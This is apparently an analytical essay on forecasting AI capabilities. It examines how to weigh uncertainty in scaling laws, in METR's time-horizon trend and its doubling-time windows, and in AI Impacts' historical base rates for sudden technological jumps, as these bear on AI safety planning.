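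Each of the 46 cases is a task combined with one group's models, prompts and scoring software. A forecaster can treat a 47th task as exchangeable with the others if the same group tests it on the same models in the same way. If she tests it on her own models, the 40% probability does not follow from the count, for the same reason that five successes at one laboratory are weak evidence that a law will hold at another.

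The choice of text for measuring loss can also matter. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, models trained on RedPajama appear to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when researchers plot performance against loss on C4, but later when they plot it against loss on computer code. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes work from 2025 which found that loss corresponds to capability across changes in model size, design and even the tokenizer, as long as the training data stay fixed. A developer who scales up one recipe without changing its data may therefore have a more homogeneous set of cases than someone who compares models from different developers. Keeping the data fixed is hard over several years, because developers keep changing them.

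### Giving each task its own uncertainty

A forecaster can forecast every task and give the irregular ones wider intervals, rather than either trusting or rejecting a curve. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) does this using published scores on 12 benchmarks for 285 models from 170 families, where a family is a set of models that share a design and training method but differ in size.

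They assume that a few hidden skills determine a model's scores. A model's level in each skill is a starting level for its family plus an amount that depends on its size and training data. Each benchmark draws on the skills with its own weights. If η is the weighted sum of a model's skills plus a constant for the benchmark, and g is the score from pure guessing, the expected score is

g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−η))

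On a test with four answer choices, g is 25%, so the expected score is 26% when η is −4, 63% when η is 0 and 91% when η is 2. The curve is nearly flat close to chance and steep in the middle, so the same formula can describe a task that shows no visible trend among weak models and a breakthrough among stronger ones. Cai and colleagues settled on four skills, anchored to benchmarks for mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning.

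The forecast for an untested model comes from many simulations. Each one draws a plausible set of values for the formula's constants, then a plausible starting level for the model's family given the scores of its other members, and then a score that includes random scatter. The prediction interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the simulated scores.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on about ten models left out of the fit, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2 with about 70 billion parameters. Nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores. They do not give a coverage percentage with this result, and "nearly all" could describe well-calibrated intervals or ones that are too wide. The intervals are also not independent tests, because several of the models are base and chat versions of the same system, and one unusually good model would score above its forecasts on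 many benchmarks at once. The fitted data included smaller models from each test model's family, so the results do not show how well the method would forecast a family with no published scores.

Most of the intervals were narrow, except those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, on which scores do not rise cleanly with model size. Most of the width came from scatter in the scores and little from uncertainty about the constants, so adding more models of the same kind would not narrow the intervals much.

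*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extend a model's past scores instead of choosing a formula for the curve. On 66 tasks, its forecasts missed actual accuracy by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped scaling laws. This suggests that some curves that don't fit a simple formula well still contain usable patterns. But an average miss does not give a range for any one task, because a few very large misses among many small ones can produce the same average as consistently moderate misses.

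### A rule fixed in advance

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran the strictest test, on a much simpler problem. He forecast when a model in training would acquire induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. If B followed A before, a model with this ability predicts B when it sees A again. Earlier research had shown that models first develop a component that attends to the previous token, and Howe used its appearance as an alarm that induction was coming.

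Howe trained 30 tiny two-layer transformers on an artificial language. The runs differed only in their random starting points, and induction appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, typically 975 steps after the alarm. He used 15 of the runs to set a 90% conformal interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and it covered all 15 of the others. An interval 300 steps wide is useful when the event times span 1,750 steps. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps of warning.

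Fifteen out of fifteen does not establish 90% coverage, because all 15 outcomes would still fall inside the intervals about 5% of the time if the true coverage were 82%. Howe also acknowledges that these runs were not a blind test. He then fixed the rule, recorded it publicly and applied it to new runs. It covered 10 of 10 runs of a wider model whose training text had fewer repetitions, and 9 of 10 runs in a different artificial language. If all 35 runs are exchangeable, 34 successes make true coverage below about 87% implausible by the same 5% standard.

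To judge whether the rule works for other kinds of training, we count each configuration as one case. After two successes with new configurations, the rule of succession gives the next one a 75% chance of succeeding. But when Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the gap between the alarm and the ability became 2.27 times as long. Halving the number of examples per step had a similar effect. A gap of about 2,200 steps is far outside an interval that ends at 1,125. The earlier configurations had left the pace of learning roughly unchanged, so they had not tested the part of the rule that failed.

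Howe looked for a better rule in 80 runs and found that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance, however long that took. The new interval, which predicts that the ability will appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm time, covered all 5 runs at another learning rate. At the 5% significance level, five successes in five runs are compatible with a true coverage as low as 55%.

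Howe also trained models that could not acquire the ability, to see whether the alarm would go off. It never did in the original language, but it went off in all ten such runs in a language where attending to the previous token is useful for other reasons. He removed these false alarms by also requiring early signs of the ability in the model's behaviour. He would not have discovered the problem if he had tested only runs in which the ability appeared.

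This evidence covers one ability in very small models and comes from a single author, who kept his own public record of the rules. Induction has a known precursor, unlike most abilities that worry developers. Howe did find the same order of events in seven series of published models from three families, with up to about a billion parameters. However, the five series from one family all acquired induction at the same point in training, and each series has only one run per configuration, so he could not use them to test whether the rule predicts differences between runs. Developers of the largest models also train each one only once and have no comparable runs in which they deliberately prevented an ability from appearing, so they could not measure such a rule's coverage or its rate of false alarms.

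## METR's time horizon: a trend drawn through a few dozen frontier models

Percentage scores are of little use for measuring models that can already do nearly everything on a test. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit, instead measures models by human working time, which has no upper limit. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Many forecasts extrapolate this trend to predict when AI systems will do work that takes people weeks or months.

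### From human times to a 50% point

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the task length is two hours. If a task has no reliable human time, METR uses an estimate. METR then runs each model on each task several times and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

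METR fits a separate curve to each model's results. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the chance is 70% on a 3-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 70 minutes. These values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, so the same model has a horizon of 12 hours or of 70 minutes depending on how reliable it has to be.

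The tasks come from about 80 families of similar tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This roughly adjusts for the effective number of cases. To get an interval for the horizon, METR redraws families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve. The interval therefore shows how much the horizon might change with other tasks of the same kind.

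On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task of that length. In METR's January 2026 note on limitations, one of its researchers stresses that the horizon also isn't the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

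### Doubling times and the choice of window

To find the trend, METR takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, plots the logarithm of the horizon against the release date and fits a straight line. The table shows the doubling times METR published in January 2026, with intervals where it gave them.

| Models released | Earlier suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
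| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day figure uses estimates from the earlier suite for models released before 2023. Only 11 of the models measured on the new suite were the best of their time, so each of these trend lines is fitted to few points.

The interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, and the doubling times for both other windows lie outside it. METR's interval covers the effect of sampling different tasks but not the effect of choosing a different starting date, so a forecaster who reports one trend line with its interval leaves out her uncertainty about which line to use.

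Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability, which is a reason to prefer a recent window. The acceleration seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cautions that it may be smaller for work that is harder to check than programming and mathematics. Searching for an acceleration can also report one that isn't there. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and searched for the date when its growth changed. They found a break in April 2024, after which the score rose 1.95 times as fast. When they applied the same method to simulated data without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average.

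Estimates of the doubling time for the same period have also changed. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By these figures, progress in 2024 was only slightly faster than the long-run trend, and most of the acceleration came in 2025.

The estimated doubling time also depends on how the trend is fitted. Under the random walk that Farmer and Lafond used for technology costs, only the first and last points determine the slope. In METR's January results, GPT-4 (released March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) has one of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one about every 150 days, compared with 131 days for the fitted line.

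On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the success curves. Its program had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to overstate the horizons of strong models and understate those of weak ones. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, so growth was a little slower than the January figures showed. If the horizon of the last model in a two-year window falls by 20% and that of the first stays the same, a doubling time of 89 days becomes 92.

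### From 12 hours to a working month

After the correction, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is about 14 times as long, which is 3.8 doublings. Counting from February 2026, the horizon would reach a working month in 25 months (early 2028) at 197 days per doubling, or in 11 months (January 2027) at 89 days. These waits are slightly too short because the starting value comes from after the correction and the doubling times come from before it. A forecaster who used only the trend since 2023 and its interval would get 13 to 20 months.

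The starting value is even less certain than the slope. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, nearly as many as it takes to get from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours. The table shows how many months it would take to reach 167 hours from each starting value.

| Doubling time | From 5.3 hours | From 12 hours | From 66 hours |
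|---|---|---|---|
| 197 days | 32 | 25 | 9 |
| 131 days | 21 | 16 | 6 |
| 89 days | 14 | 11 | 4 |

The range from 4 to 32 months has no known coverage, because nobody has assigned probabilities to the three windows.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the suite contains few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for just five of those, and none is longer than 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper limit.

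Because there is so little data on long tasks, results on short tasks can distort the estimate. METR refitted the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

Leaving out the tasks METR has made public lowers the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning problems. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

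Errors in the human times also affect the horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One correction for this noise gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours and 38 minutes, or 5 hours and 20 minutes without the public tasks. METR regards these corrections as very uncertain. Nearly all the corrected horizons fall within the original interval, and METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

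### Results above the ceiling

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours, a tenth of a working month, are unreliable with the current tasks.

METR published a new assessment on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly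 every 3.6 months.

These second-hand figures allow a rough test of the three windows. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours in February, the windows' doubling times of 197, 131 and 89 days give forecasts of 25, 37 and 63 hours. The reported outcome, a 40-hour week, is closest to the middle forecast. But that outcome is a round number, METR changed the tasks between the two measurements, and the starting value could be wrong by a factor of two or more, so the test is very weak evidence against the other two windows.

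Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How many independent cases

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public evidence available up to 12 August 2026. It covers 62 AI systems and 71 quantitative findings, 52 of which (73%) come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. Costa calculates that the findings are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 equally represented sources.

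That number is 1 divided by the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the sources' shares. METR's share contributes 0.732², or 0.536, and the others bring the sum to 0.542, which gives 1.85. Two sources with equal shares would give exactly 2. The index measures how unevenly the findings are divided among sources, not how strongly their errors are correlated, so 1.85 is not an effective number of cases in the usual statistical sense.

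The 52 findings contain fewer than 52 independent measurements. Costa records both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 systems, which would account for all 52. METR calculates each system's two horizons from the same fitted curve, and all 26 curves depend on the same tasks and the same human completion times. If METR has overestimated how long its hardest tasks take people, the horizons of all the strongest models are too high.

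The effective number of cases depends on what a forecaster wants to conclude. If she wants to know whether one model has a longer horizon than another, the 80 task families give her many partly independent comparisons. But if she wants to know whether horizons will keep doubling, she has only one series from one organisation. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, although the horizons there differ greatly in length. These trends add some support, but progress in different domains has many of the same causes.

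Costa also looked for systems with published estimates of both training compute and time horizon, and found only seven. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their compute, and his record contains no METR horizon for any of its 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download. Seven cases are too few to determine whether horizons grow with compute or merely with time, and the two possibilities lead to different forecasts if spending on compute slows down.

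Changing the tasks also changed the trend. Costa compared the old and new horizons of seven systems on a logarithmic scale and found that the line relating them had a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. The slope would be 1 if the new suite had changed every horizon by the same percentage. At 1.206, a model with four times another's horizon under the old suite would have about 5.3 times its horizon under the new one. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days under the old suite to 131 under the new one. The slope accounts for most of that fall, since 165 divided by 1.206 is 137. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

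Costa's audit is a single-author preprint, and he selected the 62 systems instead of sampling them. His record has no horizons for open-weight models, although METR's log lists horizons for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. This gap is probably due to his selection and his use of the newer suite. His comparison of the two suites has only seven points and treats the old horizons as exact. He calculates that detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would require about 31 systems.

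### Hindcasts of frontier benchmarks

Other researchers have tested extrapolations on benchmarks with longer records. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, fitted curves to the scores of smaller models and used them to forecast the scores of models with ten times the compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks, and 18 points for individual tasks. The forecasts by Gadre and colleagues were also much more accurate for the average score than for individual tasks.

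*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reduced the benchmark scores of about 100 public models to a few underlying abilities. The researchers fitted curves to weaker models and tested the curves on stronger ones. They could predict how well GPT-4 performed as an agent (a model that acts over many steps with tools) from its results on simpler tests. Their method predicts one score from others, so predicting when a model will reach that score requires a separate forecast of when a model with the other scores will appear.

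In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made such dated forecasts. They compared six methods in hindcasts on 38 models, then used one to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would score 87% and general-purpose models in a simple set-up would score 54%. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about the highest score at the time, and the benchmark's leaderboard listed about 74% for the same model in a minimal set-up. The first forecast was about 6 points too high and the second about 20 points too low. Both outcomes depend largely on one model, so they amount to little more than one test. The second forecast may have been too low because the method left out recent gains from letting models think for longer, a limitation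 that Pimpale and colleagues had noted.

Reasoning models also affected the hindcast by Ho and colleagues. They extended the trend in their capability score from the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's scores. They deliberately chose a date just before the first reasoning models, which made the test hard, but they used only one starting date, whereas Farmer and Lafond used every possible one.

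Cotra published a percentile forecast of METR's time horizon. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied that the best horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have accelerated, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She thus used her judgement to allow for the choice of window. By March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

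If the reported working week for GPT-6 Astra is right, the outcome so far is around her 80th percentile. She gave a result at least that high a one-in-five chance, so this is only weak evidence that her range was too low. Her range of 15 to 40 hours was also narrow compared with the measurement error. It spans a factor of 2.7, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans a factor of 12. Even if she had known the true horizon in advance, METR's published number could easily have fallen outside her range.

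### Forecasts that depend on the trend continuing

Published extrapolations often come without a probability that the trend will continue. Ziegler and colleagues wrote that if their results generalise to real software work and the trend continues, AI systems will automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Ho and colleagues extended their capability score to October 2028 and converted it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call the forecast naive, and the interval does not account for the chance that the trend breaks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their successors, possibly less than a year away. He adds that the estimates could be wrong or progress could meet bottlenecks,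 but he does not say how likely either is.

Ho and colleagues explain that their method does not model what drives the trend. Growth in training compute might slow down, which would lower the forecast, or AI systems might speed up AI research, which would raise it. METR says it fit an exponential instead of a curve that levels off because the horizons show no sign of slowing. When the data cover only the early part of a curve that levels off, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The data therefore can't show when growth will end, so a forecaster needs other evidence to put a probability on it.

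She can still state a probability. Suppose that in February 2026 she wanted the probability of a 167-hour horizon by the end of 2027. She might give the 131-day doubling time a weight of 50% and the other two 25% each. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon reaches the target in time at the two faster rates and just misses it at the slowest, so the probability is 75% if growth continues at one of these rates. She might estimate the chance that it continues by counting years. Growth since 2019 had lasted about seven years, and the rule of succession gives an 80% chance of two more. If any break in the trend means growth too slow to reach the target, the overall probability is 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%. But if she thinks a new trend began in 2024, it had lasted only two years, so the chance of two more is 60% and the overall probability falls to 45%. All these inputs are open to dispute, but a reader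 can see which ones matter and score the forecast once the date has passed.

Forecasts about real work also depend on whether METR's tasks represent it. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that models do worse on messier tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI systems can do in actual research, and that the gap is widening.

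Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's type of curve through the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. On this rough calculation, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is within the range of METR's windows, but its level in October was less than a tenth of a working week. A forecaster who extrapolated from METR's level to OpenAI's kind of research would be about four doublings too optimistic, even if the trend were right.

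## Sudden jumps: a base rate from 38 technology trends

A forecaster who extends METR's trend can be wrong because progress slows down or because it jumps ahead. If a new model could suddenly do what the trend predicted for ten years later, developers and governments would have little time to prepare. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) examines how often such jumps have happened in 38 technology trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct. The research group wanted to use this frequency as a starting point for expectations about AI.

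### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers measure a jump by how many years early it came. They take the progress since the last record, divide it by the previous yearly rate, and subtract the years that actually passed. They call a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate, and one of a hundred years or more large.

For example, the longest bridge span in the world grew from 577 feet in 1826 to 1,850 feet in 1929, an average of 12.4 feet a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge opened with a span of 3,501 feet. At the old rate, the extra 1,651 feet would have taken 134 years instead of two, so the jump is 132 years.

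This figure assumes that spans had been growing linearly. If they had been growing by a constant percentage, the rate before 1929 was about 1.1% a year and the same bridge came only 54 years early, which makes the jump moderate instead of large. Neither pattern fits the history of bridge spans well. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* lists eight jumps of more than ten years, and only five of them remained in a small experiment with other straight lines. The choice of curve matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, an 1858 steamship over five times as large as the warships used for comparison. It was about 400 years early if ship sizes grew exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early on a hyperbolic curve, which fits the earlier ships better.

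To allow for such doubts, the researchers call a jump robust if it clearly departs from an established trend. Grace (2020), who reported the results, judged this herself and required a larger jump where the earlier trend was noisy or sparse.

A trend can accelerate without jumping. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising 164. Yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the earlier records. A count of jumps is therefore weak evidence of how often trends accelerate, as METR's trend may have done in 2024.

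Years of progress are also an awkward unit for AI. The George Washington Bridge less than doubled the previous record span, but it counts as a large jump because spans had been growing slowly. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every 131 days, so ten years of progress would multiply it by about 250 million. If the horizon went overnight from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours, most people would call that a sudden jump, but it would be less than three years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts would not record it. A low frequency of ten-year jumps is therefore weak evidence that a jump of that size is unlikely.

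### One count, several probabilities

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years and 15 had one of more than a hundred. The trends had 88 jumps in total, from 63 events, because one event can affect several trends. Only 14 jumps were both large and robust. They came from ten events: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

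These jumps occurred in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, but the trends are not independent. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the 12 because the researchers tracked the heights of structures in several ways. The trend before it is based on two heights, 5 metres and 13 metres, thousands of years apart. Without the pyramid, the share falls to 9 in 38, or 24%. Grouping the 38 trends into their 21 areas of technology raises the share to 43%, because nine of the areas had a large, robust jump.

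All these shares cover the whole period for which the researchers had data, often several centuries, so they do not give the chance of a jump in the next decade. The table shows rates for the same jumps using other denominators.

| Unit | Frequency of large, robust jumps | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Area of technology | 43% | Has this area ever had one? |
| Trend | 32% | Has this trend ever had one? |
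| New data point in a trend | 1.4% | Will the next development be one? |
| Year of a trend | 0.1% | Will one happen this year? |

AI Impacts calculated the yearly rate of jumps for each trend and then averaged the rates. Pooling the years from all the trends can give a very different result. Suppose one trend has one jump in 100 years of data and another has none in 10,000 years. The average of their rates is 0.5% a year, but the pooled rate is one jump in 10,100 years, or about 0.01% a year. AI Impacts also gives a pooled rate of about 0.02% a year, apparently for jumps of every size, and warns that thousands of early years with poor data pull it down. The altitude data, for instance, begin around 350,000 BC.

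Even without that problem, a forecaster has to choose between a rate per year and a rate per data point. At 0.1% a year, a trend has about a 1% chance of a large, robust jump within ten years. But if an AI metric gets four new records a year, a rate of 1.4% per data point implies a 43% chance of at least one such jump over the same period. The 43% figure is probably far too high, because records that arrive every three months tend to be small steps, while many of the points in the historical data are decades apart. The 1% figure is probably too low, because the yearly rate counts a year of intense AI research the same as a year of medieval bridge building.

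The frequency of large jumps also varied with the kind of metric. The researchers distinguished features, such as the size of a ship, from measures of performance closer to the purpose of the work, such as the amount of cotton one person can clean in a day. Large jumps, robust or not, occurred in 14 of the 24 trends in features of products or technical systems, but in none of the six trends in the practical performance of products. Laplace's rule therefore gives a 58% probability of a large jump in another feature trend and 12.5% in another performance trend. The same AI system could fall into either class depending on the metric, because a benchmark score looks more like a feature and the amount of useful work a model does looks more like performance.

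Some of the jumps were also predictable from other trends. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually after 1903, but they did not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when one first flew the whole distance. It was about four times as fast as the best liners. Someone who had followed the speed and range of aeroplanes would have expected a jump in the record and would have had little need for a general base rate.

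### Where the cases came from

The 32% also depends on how the researchers found their cases. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have made sudden jumps. They asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. Then they chose metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data. They did not investigate, or did not finish investigating, about fifty of the suggestions.

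AI Impacts acknowledges that this skews the collection towards large jumps. It wanted to learn how easy such jumps are to find and when they tend to occur, and it regards the resulting frequency as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The more the selection favoured trends with jumps, the looser the bound. If 5% of all trends contain a large, robust jump, researchers would typically find one in 12 of 38 trends if they were about nine times as likely to pick a trend with such a jump as one without. If the true share is 1%, they would have to be about 46 times as likely. Nobody knows the ratio, so we can't use the 38 trends to tell whether the true share is closer to 5% or 1%.

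The count may also have missed some jumps. The researchers covered some trends only for short periods, and requiring a clear earlier trend excludes jumps in badly documented technologies. For example, the real price of books fell sharply after the invention of printing, but the earlier prices are too uncertain to establish a robust jump. These omissions probably lower the rate by less than deliberately searching for jumps raises it, but "upper bound" is still a judgement rather than a mathematical guarantee.

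### Twelve big jumps in fifty technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that other people had made for another purpose. He took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever advanced suddenly. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the advances "big", which gives a base rate of 24%.

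Sempere's method needs no numerical data, so it can include technologies that AI Impacts had to leave out. But it relies on one person's quick impressions, and he suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many of them. Wikipedia's editors may also be more likely to write the history of a technology that once advanced suddenly.

To compare his result with the earlier one, Sempere assumed that about a third of his 12 cases would turn out to be large and robust if someone measured them carefully. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, which he rounded to 10%. He also averaged the time from 1750, or from a technology's beginning if later, to its first big jump. Excluding printing, the average was 88 years, so he put the chance at roughly 1% a year for a technology that has such a jump at some point. Multiplying the two gives 0.1% a year for any technology, the same as AI Impacts' average. The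 agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the 10% depends on a guess and the 88 years leave out every technology that has not yet had a big jump.

A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the estimate seemed reasonable but might be too high, and described the group's work as a series of filters. People suggest technologies, the group looks at them briefly to pick out the strong candidates, and it then takes measurements to find which of these had large, robust jumps. The 32% is the share of strong candidates that passed the last stage, and Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of all technologies that would become strong candidates. Multiplying them gives about 8%, as in Sempere's own calculation.

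The overlap between the two lists allowed a small check. AI Impacts had investigated eight of Sempere's 50 technologies, and he had rated seven of those eight as plausibly having big jumps. Three of the seven (43%) had large, robust jumps, which suggested that the 32% was, if anything, too low for the last stage.

The researcher's strongest argument for a lower figure was that broad categories inflate the rate. Sempere's list includes categories as broad as robotics and as narrow as condoms. Robotics contains many separate technologies, and it counts as a success if any of them ever jumped. If each technology has only a 2% chance of a jump, a field of 20 independent technologies has a 33% chance of at least one. Using that 33% as the chance for a single technology would make the estimate more than 16 times too high. The researcher added that AI might be best seen as a broad field, which would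 make the higher rate appropriate, but that many jumps within it would hardly matter for safety. For example, a sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer would be less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

Sempere answered by dividing the 50 technologies into 21 broad and 29 narrower ones, and found big jumps in 24% of each group. If breadth created most of the jumps, the broad group should have had a higher rate. He suggested that a jump in one part of a broad field moves the whole field only a little, which would offset the larger number of chances for a jump. This is a good reply to the claim that breadth mostly explains his 24%, but it rests on five big jumps in one group and seven in the other. With so few cases, a true difference of 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. Sempere also judged both the breadth and the jumps himself, and he judged each field as a whole, so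 we can't tell from his result how often the individual technologies inside a field jump.

Another participant in the discussion rejected the whole distinction. He argued that with enough archival work, researchers can find some measure on which almost any development was gradual, even though it surprised most people. He thought it was more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for those who had to respond to it, such as Tokugawa Japan when foreign ships improved. That question fits the worry about AI better, but it makes counting harder because researchers need evidence of what particular people expected in each case.

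### A base rate without a number

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since used the historical count in a safety argument. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan to test safety measures on each generation of models and adjust them for the next. This works only if no generation is vastly more capable than the last. They therefore assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to computing power, research effort and data.

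Shah and colleagues' first argument for this assumption is that large jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard to improve something. The work divides into many smaller problems. If progress needs solutions to all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the solutions can replace each other, progress is the sum of many contributions, whose ups and downs partly cancel out. Researchers also tend to make the easiest big discoveries first. As historical support, Shah and colleagues cite AI Impacts' collection of century-long jumps and report the conclusion that the base rate for a jump in AI progress is "relatively low", without giving a number.

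That conclusion may come from an earlier stage of the project. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes the base rate for all technologies as "extremely low", and its remarks on whether AI is different closely resemble the summary in the DeepMind paper. But at that stage the researchers had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. By 2020 they had counted 63 events, and Grace wrote that jumps seemed more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

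There are good reasons not to give a number. The available figures run from 0.1% to 43% depending on the unit, and most are too high by an unknown factor because of how the cases were selected. In addition, AI Impacts measured progress over time, while Shah and colleagues are concerned with progress relative to inputs. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so nuclear weapons were a jump in spending as well as in explosive power. Likewise, an AI system that greatly accelerated AI research could cause a jump relative to time without violating their assumption, because research effort would have jumped too. Estimating a historical rate relative to inputs would require knowing what people spent on each of the 38 trends.

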